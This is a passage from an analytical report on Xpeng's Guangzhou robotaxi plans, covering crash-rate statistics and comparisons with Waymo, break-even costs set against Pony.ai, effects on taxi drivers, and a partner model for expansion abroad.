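Xpeng's "by 2027" meant during 2027, as He Xiaopeng's use of "next year" in Chinese makes clear. Taken literally, the phrase would mean before the end of 2026. On 25 November, 凤凰网科技 carried a report repeating the August statement. 黄 (2026) summarised the 16 November earnings call in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*, listing robotaxi plans for 2027 and 2028 but no date for rides without staff.

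If "early 2027" meant by the end of March, the later wording gives Xpeng up to nine more months. This doesn't prove a delay, since executives often round dates when speaking to investors. But Xpeng hasn't repeated the earlier date since, and it would have had an obvious reason to do so on 25 November if it still expected to remove its staff within a few months.

The wording about staff has also changed. Xpeng could claim to run "without a safety driver" while an employee sat in the front passenger seat. The May wording rules that out and is the clearest version to hold the company to. The Chinese term 无安全员 means "without a safety operator" and could exclude remote operators too, but He Xiaopeng used it just after announcing the takeover platform, so he presumably expects to keep remote operators.

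Tesla kept monitors in the front passenger seat in Austin for about seven months before it began adding unsupervised cars. If Xpeng has an operator in that seat now and takes as long, it would reach the same point in late June 2027. One company's experience in another country is a weak basis for a forecast, but mid-2027 seems more realistic than early 2027.

### How to tell when the staff have gone

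Companies and reporters use "driverless" so loosely that an announcement won't be enough. These signs would be more convincing:

- Passengers whom Xpeng didn't select film ordinary trips from pick-up to drop-off, and the videos show no employee in any seat.
- No company car follows the robotaxi. Staff in a car behind could reach a stranded vehicle within a minute, so a trip with an escort is still a supervised test.
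- Guangzhou confirms that Xpeng may carry the public with no staff on board. The August permit covers tests, and the seat it allows to be empty is the driver's.
- Xpeng publishes how many cars each remote operator handles, and whether those operators watch continuously or wait for requests.
- The rides continue for months, through heavy rain and network faults, and Xpeng reports any roads on which it has put operators back in the cars.

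## Judging safety from miles driven

A video can show that a robotaxi has no staff on board, but not that it is safe. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that human drivers on ordinary roads in four American urban areas are involved in about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles (1.6 million kilometres). Because such crashes are rare, even a dangerous robotaxi could run for months without hurting anyone. To judge its safety, an outsider needs to know how far it has driven and how often it has crashed, along with the same figures for human drivers on similar roads.

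### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, *r*, of an injury crash in every mile. Its chance of driving one mile without such a crash is 1 − *r*, and its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is approximately e⁻ʳⁿ.

A clean record over *n* miles doesn't prove that *r* is zero, but it makes high values of *r* implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

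e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after *n* miles without a crash is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 miles, for example, the bound is one crash per 1,000 miles. If the true rate were higher, the car would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash. A single crash in *n* miles raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

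### What Xpeng's 2,000 rides can prove

Xpeng said on a call with investors on 24 August that its robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 internal test rides. Neither Gasgoo's account of that call nor 黄's account of the next one, in November, includes a distance or a crash count. The calculation below therefore assumes that nobody was hurt and that the average trip was 10 kilometres. The other two rows show how the result changes with trip length.

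| Assumed average trip | Total distance | Upper bound, injury crashes per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10,000 km (6,200 miles) | 480 | 320 times |
| 10 km | 20,000 km (12,400 miles) | 240 | 160 times |
| 20 km | 40,000 km (24,900 miles) | 120 | 80 times |

The table shows that 2,000 clean rides are too few to rule out the robotaxi being 160 times as dangerous as a human driver, though it doesn't show that the robotaxi is that dangerous. An average driver would have a 98% chance of covering the same 20,000 kilometres without an injury crash, so we would expect a clean record over that distance from a good system or a fairly bad one.

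To bring the upper bound down to the human rate, Xpeng would need to drive 3/1.49, or about 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres), without an injury crash. That is more than 320,000 rides of 10 kilometres each. Xpeng opened the tests to its employees on 9 July, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi Launches Internal Employee Testing* (2026), so it averaged at most about 43 rides a day up to the August call. At that pace it would need 20 years, which puts the target out of reach for internal tests. A modest public service could realistically reach it, since a hundred taxis each driving 200 kilometres a day would need a little over five months.

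The 2 million miles are a minimum that assumes no injury crashes. One injury crash raises the required distance to 3.2 million miles. A robotaxi exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 2 million miles without an injury crash, and even one with 80% fewer crashes would have an injury crash within that distance almost half the time.

Deaths are so much rarer that judging safety by them takes far longer. Teoh and colleagues' figures give about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the rate for all American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour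 would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count. These are reasonable substitutes for deaths as long as a robotaxi's crashes are no more severe than a human driver's. A car that crashed rarely but without braking could have a low injury rate and a high death rate.

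### Waymo's 271 million miles

The strongest evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company counts about 180 crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside its cars, regardless of fault. That is 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 it would have expected at the human rate. It counts about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

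| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

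The largest reduction was at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, and make up nearly half of the remaining crashes. A robotaxi has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front.

The human benchmark affects these percentages as much as Waymo's record does. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and total traffic in the counties where the company operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They then correct for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the correction raises the human rate by nearly half. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since people crash more often in dense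 city centres than in suburbs.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so the IIHS study is a valuable check. Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies must file with the regulator, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi data rather than adding unreported ones to the human data. To do this, they read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents, from all companies, might have met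 that test.

On that basis, Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.49, so Waymo's rate was 81% lower. Seven more Waymo crashes involved injuries of unknown severity, if any, and counting them all as injury crashes still leaves Waymo's rate about 72% lower. The two studies use very different human rates, 1.49 and 3.77, but reach almost the same percentage because each counts Waymo and human crashes by the same standard. Waymo's rate is about 55% lower even when every injury it reported is compared with only the human crashes reported to police, which is unfair to Waymo.

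The choice of benchmark matters more in individual cities. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 76% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's city-weighted benchmark gives 90%. In Austin, they found that Waymo had slightly more police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. That result is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Xpeng's 2,000 rides probably cover about 2% of that distance.

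### Objections to the comparison

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to hurt. Nearly half the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board when they crashed. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer because it shows that the cars also have fewer hard collisions.

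Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes, in discussing Tesla's safety figures, that the human average includes drunk drivers and many older cars without modern safety equipment. Car age, however, explains very little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

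Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the average. Police record which crashes involved alcohol, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober, so there is no reliable crash rate for sober drivers. Waymo argues that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its service changes road safety today. That is fair for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger in Guangzhou is choosing between a robotaxi and a professional driver, who is probably sober and may well be better than average. Waymo says no public data would support a comparison with professional drivers for a wide range of crashes.

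The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so their absence doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the 82% can't be applied to the freeways from which California barred Waymo in November. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and the benchmark has no adjustment for time of day.

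IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Xpeng can't rely on this result, because its cars use different sensors and software and drive on different streets. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other companies, or even for Waymo in new places.

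### Rides with an operator on board

When an employee can take over, a crash record reflects both the car's driving and the employee's. Waymo's 271 million miles include only trips without a human driver. Xpeng announced its remote-testing permit on 27 August, three days after it reported the 2,000 rides. An operator almost certainly sat at the wheel for all of those rides, so they provide no evidence about how safely the car drives with an empty driver's seat.

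The IIHS data suggest that an operator can hide many of an automated car's driving errors. Among crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, the automated car struck the other party in 11 of 64 cases with no operator on board, but in only one of 41 with an operator. This difference would be expected if operators prevent collisions the car would have caused but can do little about those caused by others. The numbers are small, though, and the two groups include different companies and roads.

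Xpeng should report trips with an employee in the front passenger seat separately from both fully driverless trips and trips with an operator at the wheel. The employee may be able to stop the car but not steer it. Counting these trips as fully driverless would make the driverless record look longer than it is, while counting them with operator trips would hide useful evidence.

Companies can reconstruct what the car would have done without the operator, but outsiders can't check the result the way they can check a police report.

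### Why interventions per mile mislead

Interventions are far more common than crashes, so a small fleet can collect useful numbers quickly. But the average distance between interventions doesn't reflect how serious each one was. Suppose one car has 20 interventions in 10,000 kilometres, all because the operator grew tired of waiting behind delivery vans. Another has two over the same distance, both to stop it from running a red light. The second car's average is ten times better, but it is more likely to kill someone.

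The average also depends on the operator, and a company can improve its figure by telling operators to wait longer before intervening or by choosing easier roads. Guangzhou uses the average to choose which projects are eligible for subsidies, which gives companies a reason to do both. When the operator moves to the front passenger seat, interventions may fall simply because the operator can no longer reach the steering wheel.

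Even if Xpeng's cars had driven 20,000 kilometres without an intervention, they could still need one as often as every 6,700 kilometres, based on the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. A taxi driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in about a month. With nobody at the wheel, some of the situations that needed an intervention would end in crashes.

Intervention records are most useful for finding faults and for comparing successive versions of one company's software on the same roads. They would be more informative if companies separated interventions that prevented a likely crash from those that only saved time.

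### After an update or a move

The rule of three assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but a new driving model can change it immediately. On the August call, He Xiaopeng said that VLA 2.0 would receive its first major upgrade at the end of the month, increasing the number of parameters in the car's model by 3.5 times, Gasgoo reported. The first 2,000 rides therefore tested the smaller model used before the upgrade.

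Few of the reported rides may have used the upgraded model. Xpeng's count had reached 2,200 in early October, and the company was still citing "more than 2,000" in mid-November, according to 黄. If 200 rides of 10 kilometres used the upgraded model without an injury, the upper bound would be about 2,400 injury crashes per million miles, ten times as high as the one in the table. Xpeng has presumably driven many more test kilometres outside these rides, but it hasn't published them.

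Waymo also combines results from many versions of its software. The company says that researchers do the same for other safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown quickly. It assesses each new version before release using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a person. A long record across many updates is therefore evidence that Waymo's approval process works, but Xpeng's record is too short to support the same conclusion about its own process.

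Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since a small change to how the car parks need not affect how it handles junctions. Insurers deal with similar problems by giving partial weight to past experience. If Xpeng gave a million kilometres driven with an old model a weight of 30%, they would count as 300,000. The weight is a matter of judgement, so an outsider would want to know who chose it.

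A robotaxi's safety record in one city may not carry over to another. The human injury rate in Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a robotaxi that matched human drivers in Phoenix might be much safer than people in San Francisco or might crash as often as they do. Waymo's rate varies much less, between 0.52 and 0.86, which is encouraging evidence that its skills transfer between large American cities. For Xpeng, even moving from wide suburban roads to the old centre of Guangzhou would be a big change. Xpeng also needs a human benchmark from Guangzhou, because the American rate used here is only a stand-in.

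### Crash figures in China

The Chinese figures most relevant to Xpeng are Guangzhou's total of 26.33 million test kilometres and its best average distance between disengagements. Neither comes with a crash count. Human drivers in America would have about 24 injury crashes over that many kilometres, so the city's total of injury crashes would show whether its test cars as a group had done much better or worse. It wouldn't show how Xpeng compared with the other companies, or how the cars would have done without their safety operators.

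Details of individual events do become public, as they did after the Wuhan stoppage, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without the distance driven and a list of other incidents. The ministries' new rules on storing data and handling accidents will help the public only if somebody publishes the findings.

The American system is more open but still flawed. The regulator publishes a list of crashes by company, but Teoh and colleagues first had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly every description. The regulator doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo volunteered enough of it for the study. For the other companies, researchers can compare the types of crashes with those of human drivers, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. This can show whether an unusual share of a car's crashes happen at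 junctions, but not whether it crashes often.

### What Xpeng would need to publish

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month, place and type of operation, including whether any supervisor is in the car or remote. Applied to Xpeng, and extended to the staff who help its cars, a useful monthly report would look like this:

| Subject | What to publish | What an outsider could do with it |
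|---|---|---|
| Distance | Kilometres with an operator at the wheel, in the front passenger seat, and only at a remote desk | Calculate a separate crash rate for each arrangement |
| Crashes | Every collision by severity, with the seat arrangement and whether passengers were on board | Compare injury crashes with those of local drivers |
| Interventions | The number, the reason, and whether a crash was likely without them | See which dangerous mistakes still depend on a person |
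| Remote requests | Requests per 1,000 kilometres, and whether staff advised the car or drove it | Judge how far the car can manage alone |
| Operating area | Roads, hours and weather, with the date of each change and each major software update | Choose a fair human benchmark and decide which past kilometres still count |

Distance should come first, because the counts cannot be turned into rates without it. It is also the easiest figure to supply, since every car already has an odometer.

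## Opening the service and covering its costs

Xpeng needs to drive its robotaxis millions of kilometres to show that they are safe, and it can't afford to do that for long unless fares cover the cost. As of early October, most of its passengers had been its own employees, who paid almost nothing.

### From employees to invited riders

Xpeng charged employees 1 yuan per ride in the tests that began in July 2026. The company wanted to check that its payment system and service process worked, according to Monika (2026) in *XPENG names Robotaxi service 'XPENG YOYO'*.

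On 8 October Xpeng launched a mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger one such as WeChat, and began giving invitation codes to people outside the company. The cars then served only a designated part of Guangzhou, 快科技 reported. Xpeng's later demonstration permit covers the whole city, but the company plans to expand the service area gradually. It aims to open the rides to the public in December.

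The October reports don't give a fare for invited riders, so Xpeng may still charge them 1 yuan, or it may charge a normal fare or nothing. A rider's receipt would show the fare and any discount.

### One ride, from booking to drop-off

A rider enters the invitation code in the mini-program and orders a car, which drives itself to the pick-up point. While waiting, the rider can set the cabin temperature, turn on a fragrance and choose a style of music.

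Passengers can have trouble finding a robotaxi. A human driver who can't stop at the agreed spot phones the passenger and moves up to the next gap, while a robotaxi has to choose a legal stopping place and send the passenger its location. Monika reported that Xpeng plans to adjust its pick-up and drop-off points during the demonstration.

The GX has privacy glass and "zero-gravity" seats, which recline and can give a massage. Once the passenger sits down, a screen lowers in the back to show the route, films or music, and a voice assistant called Xiao P adjusts the air conditioning. The payment system completes the order after the passenger gets out at the destination.

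Xpeng offers these comforts by using a flagship SUV, the GX. Pony.ai builds its seventh-generation robotaxis from more ordinary cars, including a GAC Aion model with a list price of 139,800 to 193,600 yuan before the self-driving equipment, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). The GX's extra comfort will help Xpeng's finances only if passengers pay more for it.

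### What Xpeng measures

During the demonstration Xpeng plans to collect data on vehicle use, dispatch, service costs and fleet management.

Vehicle use is the share of a car's time on the road that it spends carrying paying passengers. A car that is on the road for 15 hours and has a passenger for six of them is in use 40% of the time. Dispatch affects how far the car drives empty. If it drives three kilometres to pick up a passenger for a six-kilometre trip, a third of that driving brings in no fare. Service costs include cleaning and charging, and fleet management determines how many cars are ready for service each morning.

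The cost data should be useful from the start, since cleaning a dirty seat takes the same time whatever the passenger paid. The data on vehicle use will be less reliable, because invitation codes limit demand while nominal fares raise it. Heavy use in October would therefore be weak evidence of how many people would pay the full price.

### The daily sum for one car

Unit break-even is the point at which one car's takings cover that car's own costs:

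daily margin = rides × net fare − (depreciation + electricity + cleaning and maintenance + insurance + remote staff + safety operator)

Xpeng hasn't published these amounts, but Pony.ai has published some of its own. In November 2025, its newest cars in Guangzhou each averaged about 23 orders and 299 yuan of net revenue a day, or 13 yuan per order, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Pony.ai said this was enough to reach unit break-even across the city. In February 2026, cars of the same generation in Shenzhen also averaged 23 orders a day but took in 338 yuan each, or 14.7 yuan per order, according to the company's announcement, *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* (2026).

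Thirteen yuan is a low fare. A conventional Guangzhou taxi took in about 27.5 yuan per trip in the second half of 2025. The average order on Ruqi, a ride-hailing platform that also runs robotaxis there, was worth 27.6 yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 第一财经's *如祺出行上半年亏损收窄超四成，Robotaxi成行业共同押注方向* (2026). Pony.ai's trips may be shorter, and "net" probably means after discounts. Either way, demand for 23 rides a day at that price doesn't show that demand would hold at twice the price.

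If 299 yuan a day was enough for each Pony.ai car to break even, each car cost no more than that per day. The company counts direct operating costs, which include electricity and the depreciation of the car and its driving equipment, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen*.

The table shows estimates of the same costs for a GX, in yuan per day. The car's price is 雷科技's estimate, and the other figures are assumptions. The car covers 200 kilometres a day, including driving without passengers, and works for about 15 hours, which takes two shifts of staff.

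| Cost | No staff on board | Operator on board | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 137 | 137 | 250,000 yuan over five years, with no resale value |
| Electricity | 32 | 32 | 20 kWh per 100 km at 0.8 yuan per kWh |
| Cleaning and maintenance | 40 | 40 | Rough guess |
| Insurance | 50 | 50 | Rough guess at the price for a human-driven taxi |
| Remote staff | 60 | 0 | One person for ten cars, at 300 yuan a shift |
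| Safety operator | 0 | 600 | One person for each car, at 300 yuan a shift |
| Total | 319 | 859 | |

The total without an operator is 20 yuan above Pony.ai's ceiling, so the estimate is probably about right overall, even if some individual amounts are wrong.

A good record can reduce the cost of insurance. After its latest renewal, Pony.ai pays about 40% of what insurance costs for a human-driven taxi, down from about 50% in 2025, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), published under its Chinese name, 小马智行. Insurers have no comparable record for Xpeng, so the table includes no discount for it. Xpeng would save 30 yuan a day with Pony.ai's discount.

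### Rides needed to break even

Dividing each total by the net fare gives the number of rides a car needs.

| Net fare per ride | Rides a day, no staff on board | Rides a day, operator on board |
|---|---|---|
| 13 yuan (Pony.ai in Guangzhou) | 25 | 67 |
| 20 yuan (in between) | 16 | 43 |
| 27.6 yuan (average Ruqi order) | 12 | 32 |

At Pony.ai's fare, a car with an operator would have to complete a ride every 13 minutes from morning to night to cover its costs, including the drive to the next passenger. That isn't possible in a city the size of Guangzhou. Even at a fare of 27.6 yuan, it would need 32 rides a day, about 50% more than a conventional taxi gets. The number needed would be higher in practice, because the calculation assumes the car drives 200 kilometres a day however many rides it gives.

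Even a cheaper operator, paid 240 yuan to cover the whole day, would raise the number of rides required at Pony.ai's fare to 39. Moving the operator to the front passenger seat, as Xpeng may have done for its November trials, saves nothing, because the finances change only when the company stops paying someone to ride in each car.

Without the operator, the target of 25 rides a day is demanding but realistic, just above what Pony.ai achieved. A new service may start well below it. In mid-2025, before Pony.ai's newest cars entered service, its vehicles each received about 15 orders a day, according to S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*. If Xpeng kept 13 yuan from each of 15 rides, a GX would lose 124 yuan a day. Xpeng would have to keep about 21 yuan per ride to break even.

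### Could Xpeng break even in the second half of 2027?

He Xiaopeng expects the Guangzhou robotaxis to reach unit break-even in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, 快科技 reported in October. It did not give the calculation behind the forecast. The timing fits Xpeng's aim to carry passengers without a safety operator in 2027, and the table shows why the robotaxis have to run without one before they can break even.

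Pony.ai's experience in Guangzhou is weak support for Xpeng's forecast. Pony.ai announced break-even there two weeks after its newest cars entered commercial service, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year*. If Xpeng removed its operators in June 2027 and broke even as quickly, it would be well ahead of its forecast. But Pony.ai had by then been charging for fully driverless rides in the city for nearly two years, so it was offering a cheaper car to customers it already had.

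Xpeng will also have to compete with Pony.ai for riders. Pony.ai has joined its two zones in Guangzhou into a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, so passengers can book long trips between Nansha and the city centre. 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) points out that these trips should raise the average fare. Xpeng's citywide permit allows it to pursue the same trips, but only if it is ready to run cars without staff over an equally large area, because a trip that needs an operator for part of the way still needs someone in the car.

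A small fleet also needs more remote staff per car. With one remote worker for every five cars, each car costs 60 yuan more a day to run and needs 30 rides instead of 25 to cover its costs at Pony.ai's fare.

The forecast is therefore possible but optimistic. Xpeng would have to remove its operators by about the middle of 2027, then within months either match or exceed Pony.ai's ride count or persuade passengers to pay noticeably more. Breaking even for a month late in the year seems achievable. Breaking even over a full quarter seems more likely in 2028, though a popular service or a cheaper car could make that happen sooner.

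Xpeng could also reach break-even sooner by changing how it accounts for its cars. Pony.ai's car is designed to last up to 600,000 kilometres, according to AAP's *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet*. If Xpeng assumed the same life for the GX, it could spread the purchase price over just over eight years instead of five, and the number of rides needed to break even would fall from 25 to 21 with no change in how the cars operate. When Xpeng announces break-even, outsiders should ask how long it expects the cars to last, whether the result covers every car in Guangzhou, and whether anyone is subsidising the fares.

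### Costs outside the sum

Some cars will earn nothing on a given day because they are being repaired or nobody needs them, but they still lose value and need insurance. In 2025, about 91% of Guangzhou's conventional taxis went out on an average day. If one robotaxi in ten stays in the depot, each of the other nine has to earn another 21 yuan, so it needs 27 rides instead of 25.

The sum also leaves out the cost of developing the driving system. Pony.ai spent 402.7 million yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026. For the 2,768 robotaxis it had at the end of September, that is about 1,580 yuan per car per day, more than five times what each car took in when it broke even in Guangzhou. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the money goes on self-driving trucks, but the spending explains how the company could still make an operating loss of 460.8 million yuan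 in the quarter. Unit break-even also leaves out the cost of starting up in new cities and expanding abroad, according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (潮涌AI, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

If a company's robotaxis each gave 30 rides a day at 13 yuan a ride and cost 319 yuan a day to run, each would contribute 71 yuan a day. The company would need about 62,000 of them to pay for research on Pony.ai's scale. Xpeng has an advantage because private car buyers already pay for much of the driving model's development, so its robotaxis have to cover only the cost of the extra work that Level 4 requires.

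### The wage that the robotaxi saves

Removing the driver saves the company that person's pay. T3, a Chinese ride-hailing company, said in its prospectus that labour makes up about 60% of the cost of a ride, or 1.2 yuan per kilometre, 第一财经 reported. For a car that drives 200 kilometres a day, that is 240 yuan.

The prospectus also includes a forecast that robotaxis will cut the cost per kilometre by 60.5% by 2030, roughly the driver's entire share. That assumes the technology adds almost nothing to the other costs. T3's figures imply that a kilometre with a human driver costs 2 yuan, while the GX estimate above works out at about 1.6. The forecast would require a cost of about 0.8 yuan, half the GX estimate. Robotaxis can probably undercut human drivers soon, but by much less than the forecast suggests.

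Guangzhou had issued 369,077 licences to ride-hailing drivers and 217,888 permits for their cars by the end of 2025, according to official figures in 南方都市报's *市场占比跌破两成，广州传统出租车承压转型之路在何方* (2026). Not every licensed driver works full time. The cars averaged 13.38 orders a day, and only a little over 60,000 of them averaged ten or more. These busier cars took in about 428 yuan a day, from which the driver may still have to pay for the car and its electricity.

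Conventional taxis have another 25,512 drivers. One of them, surnamed Liu, told the newspaper that he works about 14 hours a day and takes in a little over 500 yuan. He rents the taxi for 6,550 yuan a month, or nearly 220 yuan a day. Many of his colleagues have left, some to drive for ride-hailing platforms. Liu was talking about competition from those platforms, not robotaxis, but his experience shows how a new service can hurt drivers without anyone dismissing them. Between the second half of 2021 and the second half of 2025, a taxi's average daily takings fell by 24%, from 758 to 575 yuan, and the number of taxi drivers fell by about a third.

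In September 2026, transport authorities in neighbouring Dongguan warned that the city's taxi market was close to saturation. They said companies were testing driverless cars in some areas, though not yet running a commercial service across the city, and advised drivers to consider the technology in their investment and career plans, according to 南方都市报's *运力已趋于饱和！东莞发布上半年出租汽车市场运行监测信息* (2026). The advice is sensible for drivers about to borrow money for a car that may take years to pay off, but less useful to those who have already borrowed.

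The ride-hailing companies mostly discuss robotaxis as a way to cut costs. Ruqi plans to extend its robotaxi service to 100 cities within five years and build a fleet of more than 10,000 cars with partners. Caocao, a platform that works closely with the carmaker Geely, had deployed 140 robotaxis by the end of June and planned to add more. But it still had more than 5,000 active drivers for every robotaxi. The number of active drivers rose by 36.8% from a year earlier to a monthly average of 758,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *曹操出行2026年上半年业绩公布* (2026).

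There are still too few robotaxis to explain much of the drivers' difficulties. Even if Pony.ai moved all 2,768 of its cars to Guangzhou, they would equal 1.3% of the ride-hailing cars with permits there. At 23 orders a day each, they would complete as many orders as about 4,800 average ride-hailing cars, or 2.2% of the total.

But Pony.ai's fleet is growing fast, from just over 900 robotaxis in November 2025 to a planned 3,500 by the end of 2026. If it then tripled every year, it would reach 94,500 by the end of 2029. Few companies grow that fast for that long, and the cars would be spread over many cities. Still, a driver who takes out a five-year loan today could be competing with far more robotaxis before paying it off. Drivers may also earn less before they lose their jobs, because even a modest number of discounted rides can push down fares in a crowded market.

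### Who would do the new jobs

Robotaxis need people to answer requests for help, clean the cabins, plug in the chargers and repair the cars. T3 is developing stations for this work, and Ruqi wants a maintenance network that could support 100,000 robotaxis a year. Some of the jobs will be new, especially in remote assistance, but garages already repair human-driven taxis, and drivers already do much of the cleaning and charging themselves.

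The cost table allows a rough estimate of how many jobs the robotaxis would support. With one remote worker for ten cars and two shifts a day, 100 robotaxis would provide 20 remote shifts. The cleaning and maintenance budget would pay for at most another 13, even if none of it were spent on parts. Guangzhou has about 200 drivers for every 100 conventional taxis, so the robotaxis would support roughly one job for every six they replaced, and fewer as each remote worker handled more cars.

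Cheaper rides could increase the number of trips and create more support work. But to make up for all the lost driving jobs, there would have to be about six robotaxis for every taxi replaced, and the city's transport officials already describe the market as highly competitive. The new jobs may also go to people other than the drivers who lost theirs. A remote centre doesn't have to be in Guangzhou, and a company hiring for one may prefer someone who can work quickly across several screens over a taxi driver with 20 years' knowledge of the streets.

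## Supplying the system to partners abroad

Xpeng wants to build a robotaxi service in Guangzhou that others can copy, then sell the car and its driving system to companies that will run the taxis. It doesn't intend to run large fleets itself.

### Two versions of the timetable

On its earnings call of 16 November 2026, Xpeng said it would refine a repeatable service in Guangzhou from the fourth quarter. It plans to offer the complete system to partners worldwide in 2027 and to expand at scale from 2028, starting overseas, 黄 reported.

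Brian Gu, Xpeng's vice-chairman, had given a looser schedule in an October interview, with overseas trials in 2027 and a wider rollout in two to three years, according to CNA's *China’s Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026). That would put the wider rollout between late 2028 and late 2029, which fits the expansion planned for 2028 only if that expansion starts near the end of the year.

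Xpeng's progress in Guangzhou makes Gu's range look more realistic. The GX received its road-test permit there in January 2026, and Xpeng aims to carry passengers without a safety operator in 2027, 12 to 23 months later. If the first foreign tests began in July 2027 and took as long, a service without staff on board would start between July 2028 and June 2029. To expand at scale early in 2028, Xpeng would need a foreign regulator that moves much faster than Guangzhou's, or partners willing to pay an operator in every car.

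The first partners would also have to sign before seeing much evidence. Xpeng doesn't expect its Guangzhou cars to cover their costs before the second half of 2027, so a taxi company that orders in mid-2027 would be relying on a forecast. It could reasonably ask for a low price or the right to return the cars.

### What a partner would buy

The complete system consists of the vehicle and the automated-driving technology. Partners would operate it, according to 每日经济新闻's *何小鹏：小鹏首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01将于2027年发布* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026) lists the work Xpeng can leave to them: buying the cars, charging, maintenance, cleaning and building a local organisation. XPENG (2025) also promised partners a software development kit for connecting their own programs, such as a booking app, to the robotaxi.

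| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Build the car, its chips and its backup systems | Xpeng |
| Train and update the driving model | Xpeng |
| Buy the cars | Partner |
| Charge, clean and maintain them | Partner |
| Find passengers and take payment | Partner, or a platform such as Amap |
| Answer the cars' requests for help | Not announced |
| Obtain local permits | Not announced, but probably both |
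| Compensate people hurt in crashes | Not announced |

Supplying the system to partners abroad spares Xpeng the high costs of managing a fleet but only some of the regional regulatory work, though Gasgoo wrote in July that it avoids both. A local taxi company can apply for a taxi licence, but it can't explain to an inspector how the backup steering works or why the driving model brakes late for cyclists, so Xpeng will have to do that in every country.

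### Three sources of income

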